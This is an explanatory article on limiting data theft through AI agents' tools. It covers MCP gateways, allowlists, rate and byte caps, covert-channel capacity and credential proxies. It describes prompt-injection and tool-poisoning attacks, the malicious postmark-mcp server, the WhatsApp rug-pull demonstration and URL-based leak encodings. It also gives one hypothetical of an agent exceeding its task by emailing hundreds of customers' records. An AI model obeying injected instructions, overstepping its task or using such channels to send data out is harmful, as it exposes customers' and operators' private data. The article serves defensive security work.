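# Rate limits and egress controls on AI agents' tools as a defence against data theft

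## How an agent's ordinary tools can carry data out

Rate limits and egress controls are restrictions that an operator places on an AI agent's tools so that private data stays inside the operator's systems or leaves only slowly and in small amounts. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. The tools that let it look up an order, read a web page or answer a customer can also carry data out, and a call that leaks a customer list can look much like one that answers a customer's question.

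The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reached nearly the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after collecting more than two hundred rival definitions. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. A surrounding program (the harness), rather than the model itself, executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, from which the model produces its next step.

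Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools run by separate servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how the AI application asks each server for a list of its tools and merges the lists into one registry for the model. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for the tool's arguments. A schema can require that an argument be text, but the body of an email has to be more or less free text to be useful, and free text can contain a customer record.

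A gateway is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Every tool call must pass through it, and it can refuse, alter or record the call. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, compares such a gateway to a network firewall. Microsoft's gateway checks each call against a list of banned tools and then a list of permitted ones, asks for approval if the tool counts as sensitive, and then deducts one unit from the agent's call budget. It records every decision and refuses the call if an error occurs during a check.

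### One harmless task

Take a company whose support agent has three tools. A lookup tool queries a database of 100,000 customer records of about 200 bytes each, 20 MB in all. A fetch tool retrieves web pages, and an email tool sends messages. A customer writes in that her parcel has not arrived, and the harness hands her message to the model. Three calls follow:

1. The agent calls the lookup tool with her email address. The database returns one record, with her name, street address and parcel number.
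2. The agent calls the fetch tool with the address of the courier's tracking page, which ends in the parcel number. The page shows that the parcel is at a depot until Friday.
3. The agent calls the email tool with her address as the recipient and a short reply that repeats her name, her street address and the new date.

Private data has now left the company twice without anything going wrong. The parcel number went out inside a web address, and the name and street address inside a message. Both transfers are egress, which means any data leaving the boundary the operator controls. Neither is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary, gives the official US wording, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The US standards institute NIST uses the term *information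 exchange* for legitimate transfers across the system boundary that serve a business function. The difference between exfiltration and a legitimate transfer is whether the recipient is entitled to the data, which cannot be determined from the bytes alone. A rule that nothing private may ever leave would be easy to enforce, but the support desk could not operate under it.

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in outside text | Can send data out |
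|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Yes | Some, in fields that customers filled in | No |
| Fetch | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
| Email | No | No | Yes, in the recipient, subject and body |

The customer's own message is outside text too, and it reaches the model before any tool does.

A sink is a tool or destination through which data can leave, such as email. Fetching a web page or running a search can also carry data out, because the request goes to whoever runs the server. Fetching is easier to overlook than email because people think of it as reading. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a September 2025 report that hidden text in a PDF could lead the agent in Notion, a workplace software product, to put client names and revenue figures into a web search.

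The "some" in the table's first row also matters, because a company's own database is not automatically a source of trusted text. In the same month, researchers demonstrated a leak from AgentForce, the agent product of the software company Salesforce, as Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. They submitted instructions through a public form for sales enquiries, and the instructions stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. The agent then put the email addresses of sales leads in the web address of an image, and loading the image sent them to the researchers' server. Salesforce has since fixed the fault.

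### The lethal trifecta

Both leaks used prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. NIST calls this "agent hijacking" when the instructions lead the agent to take harmful actions, and considers many current agents vulnerable to it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that a prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they receive the user's request, web pages and database records as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell from an instruction's source whether to follow it. A warning in the prompt makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but cannot guarantee that it will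 ignore them, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run and an attacker can keep rephrasing the injection.

This is also why Willison distrusts products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade in security. If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the filter stops 99% of attempts, the attacker needs about 100 for the same odds. These figures probably overstate the protection a filter gives, because support tickets are free to send and a real attacker learns from each failure.

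Willison concludes that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the ability to send data is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, takes this approach by using fixed rules to limit outbound network requests. OpenAI says injected instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers.

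The best evidence against Willison's position is a test that Anthropic published in August 2026 of the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent, in which software instead of the user approves the agent's actions. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models. Willison would like to believe the result but wants independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that the agent installs as a normal step of its work. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and a fixed set of scenarios is an easier test than an attacker who adapts. The result weakens the claim that models will nearly always fall for injected instructions, but it isn't the guarantee that Willison is asking for.

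A harder problem for his advice is that some jobs need all three conditions. Lecture slides from UT Austin note that the task often fixes one condition (an agent that reviews code from strangers must read what strangers wrote) and recommend cutting another. The support agent's task fixes all three, because the ticket is untrusted text, the customer's record is private and the reply has to go out. The operator can only narrow them, for instance with an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others. But a narrowed condition is still present, so the operator can't be as certain of preventing theft as if it had been removed.

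### Four causes of a leak

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists data theft through an agent's tools as AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The entry in the July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026), MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, describes an adversary who has sensitive information encoded into a tool's input parameters and sent to a place the adversary controls, "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". The examples include sending emails, editing documents and updating customer records. MITRE rates the technique "Realized", while it rates many others only "Feasible" or "Demonstrated". MITRE's catalogue of defences has a separate page for the technique, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which gives the same number and name but does not yet link it to any of the digital objects that the catalogue uses to connect attacks to countermeasures.

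The entry covers two causes, both with an adversary behind them. A fuller list has four.

- Injected instructions: the agent reads a ticket or a page that contains orders from an outsider, and carries them out with its own legitimate tools.
- A malicious tool: the tool does its advertised job and also steals, or its description misleads the model.
- A tampered model: someone has altered the model before the operator installed it, by poisoning its training data or by publishing a doctored copy. MITRE has a separate entry for doctored models, AML.T0115.001, and also rates it "Realized".
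- An agent exceeding its task unprompted: no attacker is involved at all. The support agent, trying to be thorough about the missing parcel, might look up 500 customers on the same delivery route and email the whole list to the courier.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made similar distinctions when it asked the public for advice on securing agents. CADE's summary of the request, *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, distinguishes between hostile data, compromised models, and harm that agents may do without any attacker.

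Defences aimed at a single cause miss the others. A filter for hidden instructions does not catch a fault in the model's weights, and vetting every tool does not help if a legitimate email tool receives a malicious request. Yet in each of the four cases, private data has to move from somewhere the agent can read it to somewhere outside, nearly always through a tool call. A control outside the model can act on that call. If a rule allows five customer records per task, the gateway refuses the sixth, whatever caused the request. The model cannot persuade the gateway to make an exception, unless the rule itself depends on a language model's judgement.

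The gateway cannot judge motives, so it will also refuse the occasional honest request for a sixth record. It is weakest against a malicious tool, which can pass on whatever it receives after a valid call. The gateway can only limit what such a tool receives. If the operator runs the tool, network controls around it can restrict what it sends out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a coding agent's application has started another program, the application can no longer observe or stop what that program does. The guidance therefore calls for the operating system to enforce the restrictions, and it lists control of outgoing network traffic among its mandatory measures.

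### Containing the loss

Better training, injection filters and tool vetting are meant to prevent an attempt at data theft, or at least make it fail early, while limits on tools mostly reduce how much data is lost if it succeeds. The expected loss from one attempt is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the number of records that leave when it does. These two kinds of defence reduce different factors, so an operator can sensibly pay for both.

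Without a limit, one hijacked task could in principle expose all 100,000 records. A limit of five records per task reduces that to at most five records, about 1,000 bytes, so an attacker would have to hijack 20,000 tasks to steal the whole table. The limit greatly improves protection for bulk data but does almost nothing for a secret that fits in one record, such as a password, because a single successful theft is enough to do harm.

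Applications can instead ask a person to approve each call, but people are poor at catching dangerous ones. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), like the Model Context Protocol (2024), recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call goes out, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". But when Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it, according to figures that Willison relays. Anthropic has a product to promote, but NVIDIA also warns that users who face constant prompts start approving them out of habit, without reading them.

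Automatic controls can act at five points, and the parcel task gives a normal value for each:

- Read: how much private data the agent may take in. The parcel task needs one record.
- Arguments: what a call may contain. A tracking number has a known length and format, and a gateway can refuse anything longer. Some room always remains for a covert channel, a way of sending information through a feature not meant to carry it, such as timing or word choice.
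- Destination: where a call may go. The task needs the courier's site and the address already on the customer's record.
- Rate: how often and how much. The task makes one fetch and sends one email. Model Context Protocol obliges every server to limit the rate of tool calls but names no figure. A server can also count only the calls that reach it, so a cap across all three tools has to sit in the gateway.
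- Record: what the operator keeps about each call. A log stops nothing by itself, but without one nobody would notice that 20,000 tickets in a month had each led to a lookup of exactly five customers.

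## Why a tool that looks clean can still leak

Operators usually vet a tool before the agent uses it, by reading its description and perhaps its code. This catches some bad tools, but private data can still leave through approved tools in three ways. A tool that works as advertised can carry the data out in the arguments the agent passes to it. A malicious tool can do its advertised job and also send a copy of the data to someone else. Tools that are harmless individually can leak data when one agent has access to all of them.

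### Honest tools that carry data in their arguments

The support agent's fetch tool can leak private data in the URLs it requests, even though a reviewer would probably class it as read-only because it changes nothing on the sites it visits. The tracking page's URL already carried the parcel number. If injected instructions led the agent to put a customer's name and street address into a URL on another site, the tool would request that page just as it requested the tracking page. Reading the code more carefully would not help, because a fetch or search tool can leak this way even when its code is correct.

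A tool call does not always show who will receive the data. Anthropic once published an MCP server for posting messages in Slack, the workplace chat service, but no longer maintains it. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, from a blog on AI security, explains how that tool could leak data. Slack automatically loads links in messages to show previews. If an agent posts a link to an outside server, even in a private channel that only employees read, the preview request sends that server whatever data the agent put in the link. An operator who had restricted the tool to that channel could reasonably have thought that nothing could get out. To find the leak in advance, a reviewer would have to know how Slack treats links, which the tool's code does not show.

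### A tool that does its job and steals as well

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software, and its owner maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer copied that server's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of software packages. The security company Koi discovered that the copy was stealing email and described it as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

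According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a single line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. He received copies of password resets, invoices and internal memos. An agent using the package had no way to notice, because the tool sent each email as requested and correctly reported that it had been sent.

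Koi sells software that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, and that software flagged the new version. Koi's researchers then read the code and wrote to the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but the copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

Nobody knows how much mail he collected. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that he received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Both the one-fifth and the number of emails per organisation are guesses, and Koi has a product to sell. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. That is barely more than a week's worth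 at Koi's rate, so the package must have been very new. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says it was first published on 15 September, two days before the bad version.

If that date is right, Koi's warning about tools that behave well for months and then turn bad describes a real danger but doesn't fit this case. Fifteen clean versions in two days look more like a track record built in a hurry. A reviewer who took the long list of versions as a sign of maturity would have been misled.

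Suppose the support agent had sent its replies through this package, at 50 emails a day (the top of Koi's guess) and with one customer's details in each. The thief would have received about 400 records, or 80 KB out of 20 MB, between 17 September and 25 September, the date Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives for Koi's report. The loss stays small only because the agent puts one record in each email. An agent that emailed the full customer list to a manager every Friday would have lost all 100,000 records in one call.

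### Tools that change after approval

Many users of postmark-mcp got the bad version automatically. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that people commonly set their MCP servers to run the latest version. A remote server runs on the provider's machines, so users don't have to install an update at all. Once the provider changes the code, the next call runs the new version.

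The provider can also change the tool's description. Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull". Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described rug pulls along with "tool poisoning", a form of prompt injection that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model reads the full description to know when and how to use the tool, but the user often sees only a short summary.

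A week later the same company, Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, combined the two techniques in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a second server of their own, whose only tool offered a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved the tool. At the second launch, the server replaced it with one that told the agent to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to the researchers' number, with the user's chat history attached. The agent did so, and the client did not notify the user that the description had changed.

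The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. The data left through the WhatsApp tool, which was legitimate and which the user had deliberately connected. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack depended only on the server's text, and its code stole nothing. The client did ask the user to confirm the message, but the dialogue showed a short greeting and hid the rest beyond the edge of the window.

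In a follow-up experiment, Invariant Labs left out the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. The agent read the message while listing recent chats and then leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work than poisoning a tool's description. The researchers suspect that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description, but they did not test this.

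A tool can be dangerous without ever changing if its harmful instructions take effect only under certain conditions. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) shows how instructions in a tool's description can stay inactive until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you", or until something that looks like a password or a financial identifier appears in the conversation. A tester who tries the tool for an afternoon with invented data may never trigger them. Someone who reads the whole description would still see the instructions, so this trick is more effective against testing than against careful reading.

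Checking a tool's description and schema won't reveal malicious instructions in its replies, since those exist only once the tool is in use. Errico and colleagues built a remote server that offers software documentation and a feedback form. When an agent submitted feedback, the server returned a thank-you message followed by a request for the contents of configuration files, supposedly to satisfy company policy. The description and schema contained nothing suspicious, and customers cannot inspect the code that generates a remote server's replies.

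Approving an MCP server also approves more tools than people expect. GitHub's official server already offers more than 90, including one that deletes files. Errico and colleagues report that almost all applications that use MCP switch on new tools as soon as a server adds them, so approving a server today in effect approves any tool it adds later, unless a gateway limits the agent to a list of individual tools.

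### Harmless tools in combination

The support agent's lookup, fetch and email tools are each ordinary, but together they meet all the conditions of the lethal trifecta, so a reviewer who vets them one at a time would miss the problem.

In July 2025, Croce and South demonstrated a leak across two servers, described in *Trivial Trojans* (2025). They added fewer than 25 lines to the weather server that Anthropic publishes as a teaching example. They also connected a legitimate server for the British bank Monzo, using one author's account. When he asked for a forecast, the weather server returned instructions for giving "budget-conscious" advice, such as whether to take a taxi in the rain, which required his account balance. The agent looked up the balance and passed it to a tool on the weather server, which sent it to a public web page along with his location and the time. The set-up took under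 two hours and cost nothing.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about combinations than Croce and South suggest. Their weather server included a tool whose only purpose was to send data away, and a reviewer who asked why a weather service needs such a tool could have stopped the attack. The client also asked for confirmation before every call, including the last one. Croce and South assumed that users would approve the calls without checking them, but the only user was one of them. The demonstration does show that the bank's server can leak data without having a flaw of its own. It released the balance to an agent with permission to read it, and it had no information about where the agent would send the number next.

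In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues studied combinations of tools in which none is malicious. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools and looked for the three abilities that make up the lethal trifecta. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, people checked the results, and the researchers then ran the candidates to see whether they worked.

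| Ability | Servers with at least one such tool | Share of 1,360 |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in outside text | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reading private data | 155 | 11.4% |
| Sending data out | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one of these | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three | 2 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who examined the servers one by one would find only two that could carry out a complete theft alone, but people rarely connect just one server. If someone picked ten of the 1,360 at random, there would be about a one in five chance that together they had all three abilities. With twenty servers, the chance would be about three in five. Real users choose servers to suit their tasks, and someone who wants help with office work will look for exactly the servers that read files and send mail.

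The counts are probably too low as well. Based on their descriptions alone, 5,666 tools looked risky, and the researchers confirmed 1,062 of them by running them. Some of the others were surely false alarms, but an unconfirmed tool is not necessarily safe. About 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that the researchers could not easily get, and others would not run reliably.

Zhao and colleagues then assembled ten sets of three tools, most of them from popular servers, and planted instructions on a page or in an email that the agent would read. They tried each set ten times. Nine sets leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The set that leaked most often, in eight of its ten attempts, combined a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail. The set that never leaked had tools with little in common (a web scraper, a planning board and a catalogue of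 record collections), and the researchers think there was no natural way for the agent to go from one tool to the next.

How often data leaked depended heavily on the model. In a further test of the fetcher, file reader and Gmail, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in roughly three quarters of theirs. This agrees with the later result for Claude Code and has the same weakness, because the researchers used three fixed prompts and did not adapt them to the models that resisted. They had also switched off user confirmation, which might have stopped some of the leaks, but many people work without it. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run without asking.

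### What vetting examines and what it misses

A reviewer can look at four things before approving a tool: its description, its schema, its source code and its version.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Hidden instructions to the model | Code that does more than the description states, and later edits |
| Schema | A free-text field that the tool has no use for | Private data in a field that needs free text |
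| Source code | An extra recipient or an unexpected network request | Remote code that the operator cannot read, and misuse of correct code |
| Version | A newer release than the approved one | Theft that was there from the start, and silent changes on a remote server |

A tool's schema, which defines the inputs it accepts, deserves more attention than it usually gets. In its first demonstration of tool poisoning, Invariant Labs used a tool that added two numbers but also had a text field called a side note. Following hidden instructions, the agent read a private access key from the user's computer and passed it in that field. A tool that adds numbers doesn't need a text field, so a reviewer could have rejected it without reading any code or noticing the instructions. Checking for unnecessary text fields doesn't help with email tools, which need a free-text field.

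Software that checks code can miss a poisoned tool description because the description contains no faulty code, only ordinary sentences that a model may obey. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys scanners that try to detect such descriptions. One scanner, called MCP-Guard, first searches for known patterns, then applies a neural network trained on examples of MCP attacks, and refers uncertain cases to a language model. Such a scanner can detect malicious instructions written in ordinary language, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker can test a description against it before publishing.

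A developer only has to prove ownership of a GitHub repository or a web domain to list a server in the official MCP registry, according to Errico and colleagues. Nobody reviews the code or scans it for malware. The listing shows who published the server, which is useful after a theft, but users can easily mistake it for an endorsement.

### Pinning, signing and repeated scanning

The usual reply is that vetting works if it continues after the first approval. The simplest way to do this is to pin the version, so that the agent may use only the exact release the operator has chosen. Invariant Labs also recommends storing a hash of the tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and comparing it with the current description's hash before each use. Errico and colleagues go further and propose that a company keep a private registry, review every server in it, and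 repeat the whole review for each update.

Pinning would have protected anyone who had approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but for anyone who first installed version 1.0.16, it would have kept the malicious line of code in place. Pinning also delays fixes. Researchers found a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects to remote servers and has more than 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Anyone who had pinned a vulnerable version would have stayed exposed until a reviewer approved the fix. With a remote server, the operator can pin the tool's description but not the code behind it.

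*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP. The provider digitally signs a tool's complete definition, including its description, schema, version number and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature before offering the tool to the model, and stores a hash of the definition the user approved. If the definition later changes in any way, the client asks for approval again, even if the version number is the same. This would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, provided the user read the new description before approving it.

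However, a signature covers the tool's definition, and the theft in postmark-mcp was in the code. The added line changed neither the tool's arguments nor its description, so the old signature would have remained valid. Bhatt and colleagues require a new signed version whenever a tool's function changes, but a thief can fail to declare the change. They also let the provider include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the answers it gives, but adding a blind copy changes neither. ETDI could have helped with the impersonation, because the developer could not have signed as Postmark. He could still have signed under his own name, though, and his users would have had to notice the difference.

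The ETDI paper also lists the scheme's drawbacks. Providers have to manage signing keys, many providers and clients have to adopt the scheme before it protects much, and the approval screens have to be clear enough for people to use properly.

Repeated scanning checks what a tool does, and it caught postmark-mcp. Koi published its warning eight days after the bad version appeared, which is quick for a theft that no user had reported. But a scanner can find a change only after its release, and it can't recover mail stolen in the meantime. A scanner also can't see a remote server's code, so it can only compare the server's descriptions and replies with earlier ones.

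All three remedies target malicious tools. They do little against a leak through the fetch tool, which is benign and is the same program, with the same valid signature, on the day of the leak as on the day of approval. They also do little against combinations of benign tools. Zhao and colleagues make this point about existing scanners, which look for malicious servers and so cannot detect a chain of benign ones.

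### Limits on what a tool does in use

Preventing a non-malicious tool from leaking data requires examining each call. Whether a fetch is safe depends on the address it contains and on what the agent has already read, and neither exists when the tool is approved. Similarly, a combination of tools becomes dangerous only when data from one reaches another. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems grouped by remedy, makes a similar distinction. It pairs changes after an audit with signing and related identity checks, chains of harmless tools with isolating outside text from the model's instructions, and data theft with quotas and monitoring of data flows.

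Bhatt and colleagues propose combining signatures with a program that checks each call against a policy before it runs, based on who is asking, which resource the tool would access and what has happened earlier in the session. The program also records which tools have called which. The operator can forbid particular sequences, such as a bank lookup followed by a message to an outside service, and can cap how often a tool runs in a given period. Each check adds some delay, and someone has to write and maintain the policies, but the rules apply whether or not a tool is malicious.

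Approval still matters, because a gateway can inspect only the tool's name, the arguments and the reply. For postmark-mcp, that would have been one permitted recipient, a subject line, a normal message and a report of success. The server added the thief's address afterwards, so no rule about recipients at the gateway could have caught it. A network restriction around the server might have failed too, because the stolen copy went to an extra recipient on an ordinary email. A rule that let the server reach Postmark's mail service would presumably have let the copy through. Users could find the copy in the log of sent mail, where Koi advises searching for the developer's domain.

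An operator can see even less of what happens inside a remote tool. Once the data has arrived, the tool's provider can store it, pass it on or lose it, and the company's gateway records the same successful call in every case. Data can also leak by accident. Errico and colleagues mention that a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a provider of project-management software, exposed data across different customers' accounts. An operator therefore has to limit what a remote tool receives to data the company could tolerate becoming public. For the parcel reply, that might mean leaving out the street address, which the customer already knows.

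## How much a tool call can carry

An operator who decides which data a tool may receive also needs to know how much private data fits into one call. This question predates agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A program that does its job badly produces wrong answers, but one that leaks data generally leaves no sign, which is also why users of postmark-mcp noticed nothing.

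### The confinement problem

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others, which Lampson named covert channels, use features that nobody built for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program on the same machine can read the changes in speed as a message. The changes may be tiny and noisy, but with a suitable code the information still gets through, though more slowly.

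Lampson's example of the bill is closer to an agent's tools. The program's owner has to receive a bill for its use, and the program can encode data in that bill. Lampson called this kind of channel legitimate. He estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", while reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures. An agent likewise decides what a tool call's arguments contain, and they have to go to someone outside who reads them.

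He proposed that the customer should determine everything that goes into both kinds of channel. For bills, the customer would calculate the amount from the owner's published prices, and the owner could accept it or refuse the job. In the parcel task, the gateway could likewise build the tracking page's address from the parcel number in the database, so that the agent would have nothing to write. For covert channels, the computer would also have to enforce the customer's choice, for instance by slowing the program to a fixed pace.

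Lampson warned that this enforcement could add a lot of overhead, and Steven Lipner agreed in a 1975 reply. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that operators could close the legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system down unreasonably. His optimism about legitimate channels is more justified for bills than for emails, which need free text.

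Lampson also required that a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. The customer can't confine a remote tool, so they can meet this requirement only by trusting it.

Lampson suggested leaving the covert channels open and limiting how much data they can carry, as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. Rate limits and quotas apply the same idea to an agent's legitimate channels.

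### Counting the bits

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, measured in bits per call or per second. One bit can answer one yes-or-no question. If a call can take M forms that the recipient can tell apart, its capacity is log₂ M bits, so a call with eight forms can carry 3 bits. N calls have Mᴺ possible sequences, so together they carry at most N × log₂ M bits.

M has to count everything the recipient can observe, including the absence of a call. Suppose an agent may make only one fixed request to one fixed page. The recipient can see whether the request arrives, so M is 2 and the agent can leak one bit, which is enough to reveal whether a particular person is a customer. Counting only the request itself would give log₂ 1, or zero bits. Metere (2026) concedes in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent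 can always leak one bit by making or withholding a call, then tries to reduce the remaining leakage.

The timing of a call can carry additional information. If the agent may make its one request at any second within an hour, the recipient can distinguish 3,600 moments plus no request at all, which is about 11.8 bits, slightly less than the 13.3 or so in a four-digit PIN.

In practice, thieves get less data out than the capacity allows, because networks delay requests and models make mistakes when they encode data. If the operator has correctly counted the forms a call can take, no encoding can exceed the capacity, even one that nobody has invented yet. A filter for known tricks can't offer that protection. Counting the forms correctly is difficult because it is easy to forget a feature such as timing.

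### The fetch tool

Anthropic's web fetch tool for its Claude models rejects any web address longer than 250 characters. If the support agent's fetch tool has the same limit, and the server's name and other fixed parts take up about 30 characters, the agent can choose the remaining 220. Upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two punctuation marks give 64 options for each character, so each carries 6 bits. One fetch can therefore carry 220 × 6 = 1,320 bits, or 165 bytes.

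Stealing the 20 MB customer table at 165 bytes per fetch takes about 121,000 fetches. At 60 fetches a minute, that is 34 hours, so a theft that began on Friday evening would finish before dawn on Sunday. A 256-bit cryptographic key takes only 43 characters and fits in one fetch.

The theft would probably take less than the estimated 34 hours. The calculation treats every byte of the table as unpredictable, but customer records consist mostly of ordinary letters and digits. A 200-character record would fit almost unchanged into the 220 free characters, reducing the total to about 100,000 fetches. A thief who wanted only the email addresses, at around 25 characters each, would need about 11,400 fetches, which would take a little over three hours. An operator should therefore base the limit on the most valuable column, which may be much smaller than the whole table.

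Anthropic's actual tool is stricter and lets Claude fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. This removes the 220 free characters, but the choice of which address to fetch still carries information. If an attacker's page offers 26 links, one for each letter of the alphabet, each fetch carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A real leak in 2026 proceeded letter by letter in this way. At 60 fetches a minute, leaking the key takes 55 fetches and less than a minute, while leaking the customer table takes 34 million fetches and more than a year.

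Offering more links helps the attacker only a little. A page with 4,096 links raises the capacity to 12 bits per fetch, but the key still takes 22 fetches. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers concerned about data theft to consider switching the tool off, limiting the number of fetches or restricting which sites it can fetch from.

### The email tool

Email can carry far more. At 1 MB a message, 20 messages hold the whole customer table. Even a limit of 50 emails a day would let a thief send out 50 MB a day, or two and a half times the table. A cap on calls gives almost no protection without a cap on bytes.

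The parcel reply takes well under 2,000 bytes. If the gateway refuses any email over 2,000 bytes, 50 emails a day can carry at most 100,000 bytes, or 500 records, and sending the full table would take 200 days. The agent can answer as many customers as before, though a person will need to send the occasional long reply.

The gateway has to measure the bytes that leave, because they can be many more than the agent writes. Anthropic estimates that a 10 kB web page is about 2,500 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At that rate, a 1 MB message is about 250,000 tokens, which is a lot for a model to write, and the customer table is about five million. But if the email tool can attach files, the agent can send a megabyte by supplying a file name, and a check on the length of the arguments would count only a dozen characters. A support agent that never needs to send files is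 safer with an email tool that cannot attach them.

### Large secrets and small ones

The minimum number of calls needed to leak a secret is its size divided by the amount of data one call can carry. Dividing that number by the permitted call rate gives the minimum time the leak would take.

| Channel | Capacity per call | Calls to leak a 256-bit key | Calls to leak the 20 MB table |
|---|---|---|---|
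| One fixed request, made or not made | 1 bit | 256, counting silences | 160 million, counting silences |
| Fetch, choice of 26 links | 4.7 bits | 55 | 34 million |
| Fetch, 220 free characters | 1,320 bits | 1 | 121,000 |
| Email of up to 2,000 bytes | 16,000 bits | 1 | 10,000 |
| Email of up to 1 MB | 8 million bits | 1 | 20 |

Like the cap of five records per task, limits on volume protect large secrets but barely protect small ones. If the agent can only choose among 26 links instead of sending a 1 MB email, stealing the table takes 1.7 million times as many calls, but stealing the key takes only 55 calls instead of one. To protect the key by limiting volume alone, the operator would have to keep the total the agent sends during the key's lifetime below 256 bits (32 bytes), which is less than a line of an email.

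### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A small secret is safest if the agent never has it. Agents often use services that require credentials, such as a database password. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how an agent can use a credential without having it. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, and its outgoing requests pass through a proxy outside the sandbox. When the agent sends a request to a particular server, the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request. Because the agent never has the credential, it cannot leak it, however much data its tools can carry.

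Cloudflare compares its proxy, which holds the credentials, with two common alternatives. The simpler one is to put an access token in the sandbox, but the agent could leak it, so the operator has to make it expire and keep replacing it. The other is to give the agent a token that only proves its identity, which it exchanges for a very short-lived access token. Many services do not support this exchange, and for those the operator has to build the exchange service. Cloudflare sells the proxy and has an interest in pointing out these drawbacks, but any gateway that holds the credentials can work the same way.

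The proxy keeps the password secret but does not stop a hijacked agent from using it. An agent that can query the customer database through the proxy can also run a thief's queries and send out the results. But without the password, the thief cannot log in from another machine and query the database without limits, so the theft stops once the operator shuts down the agent.

The proxy must add the credential only to requests for the intended server, as in Cloudflare's examples. Otherwise, the agent could send a request to an attacker's server and the proxy would include the credential. The operator should also check that the service never repeats the credential in its replies, because the agent reads them.

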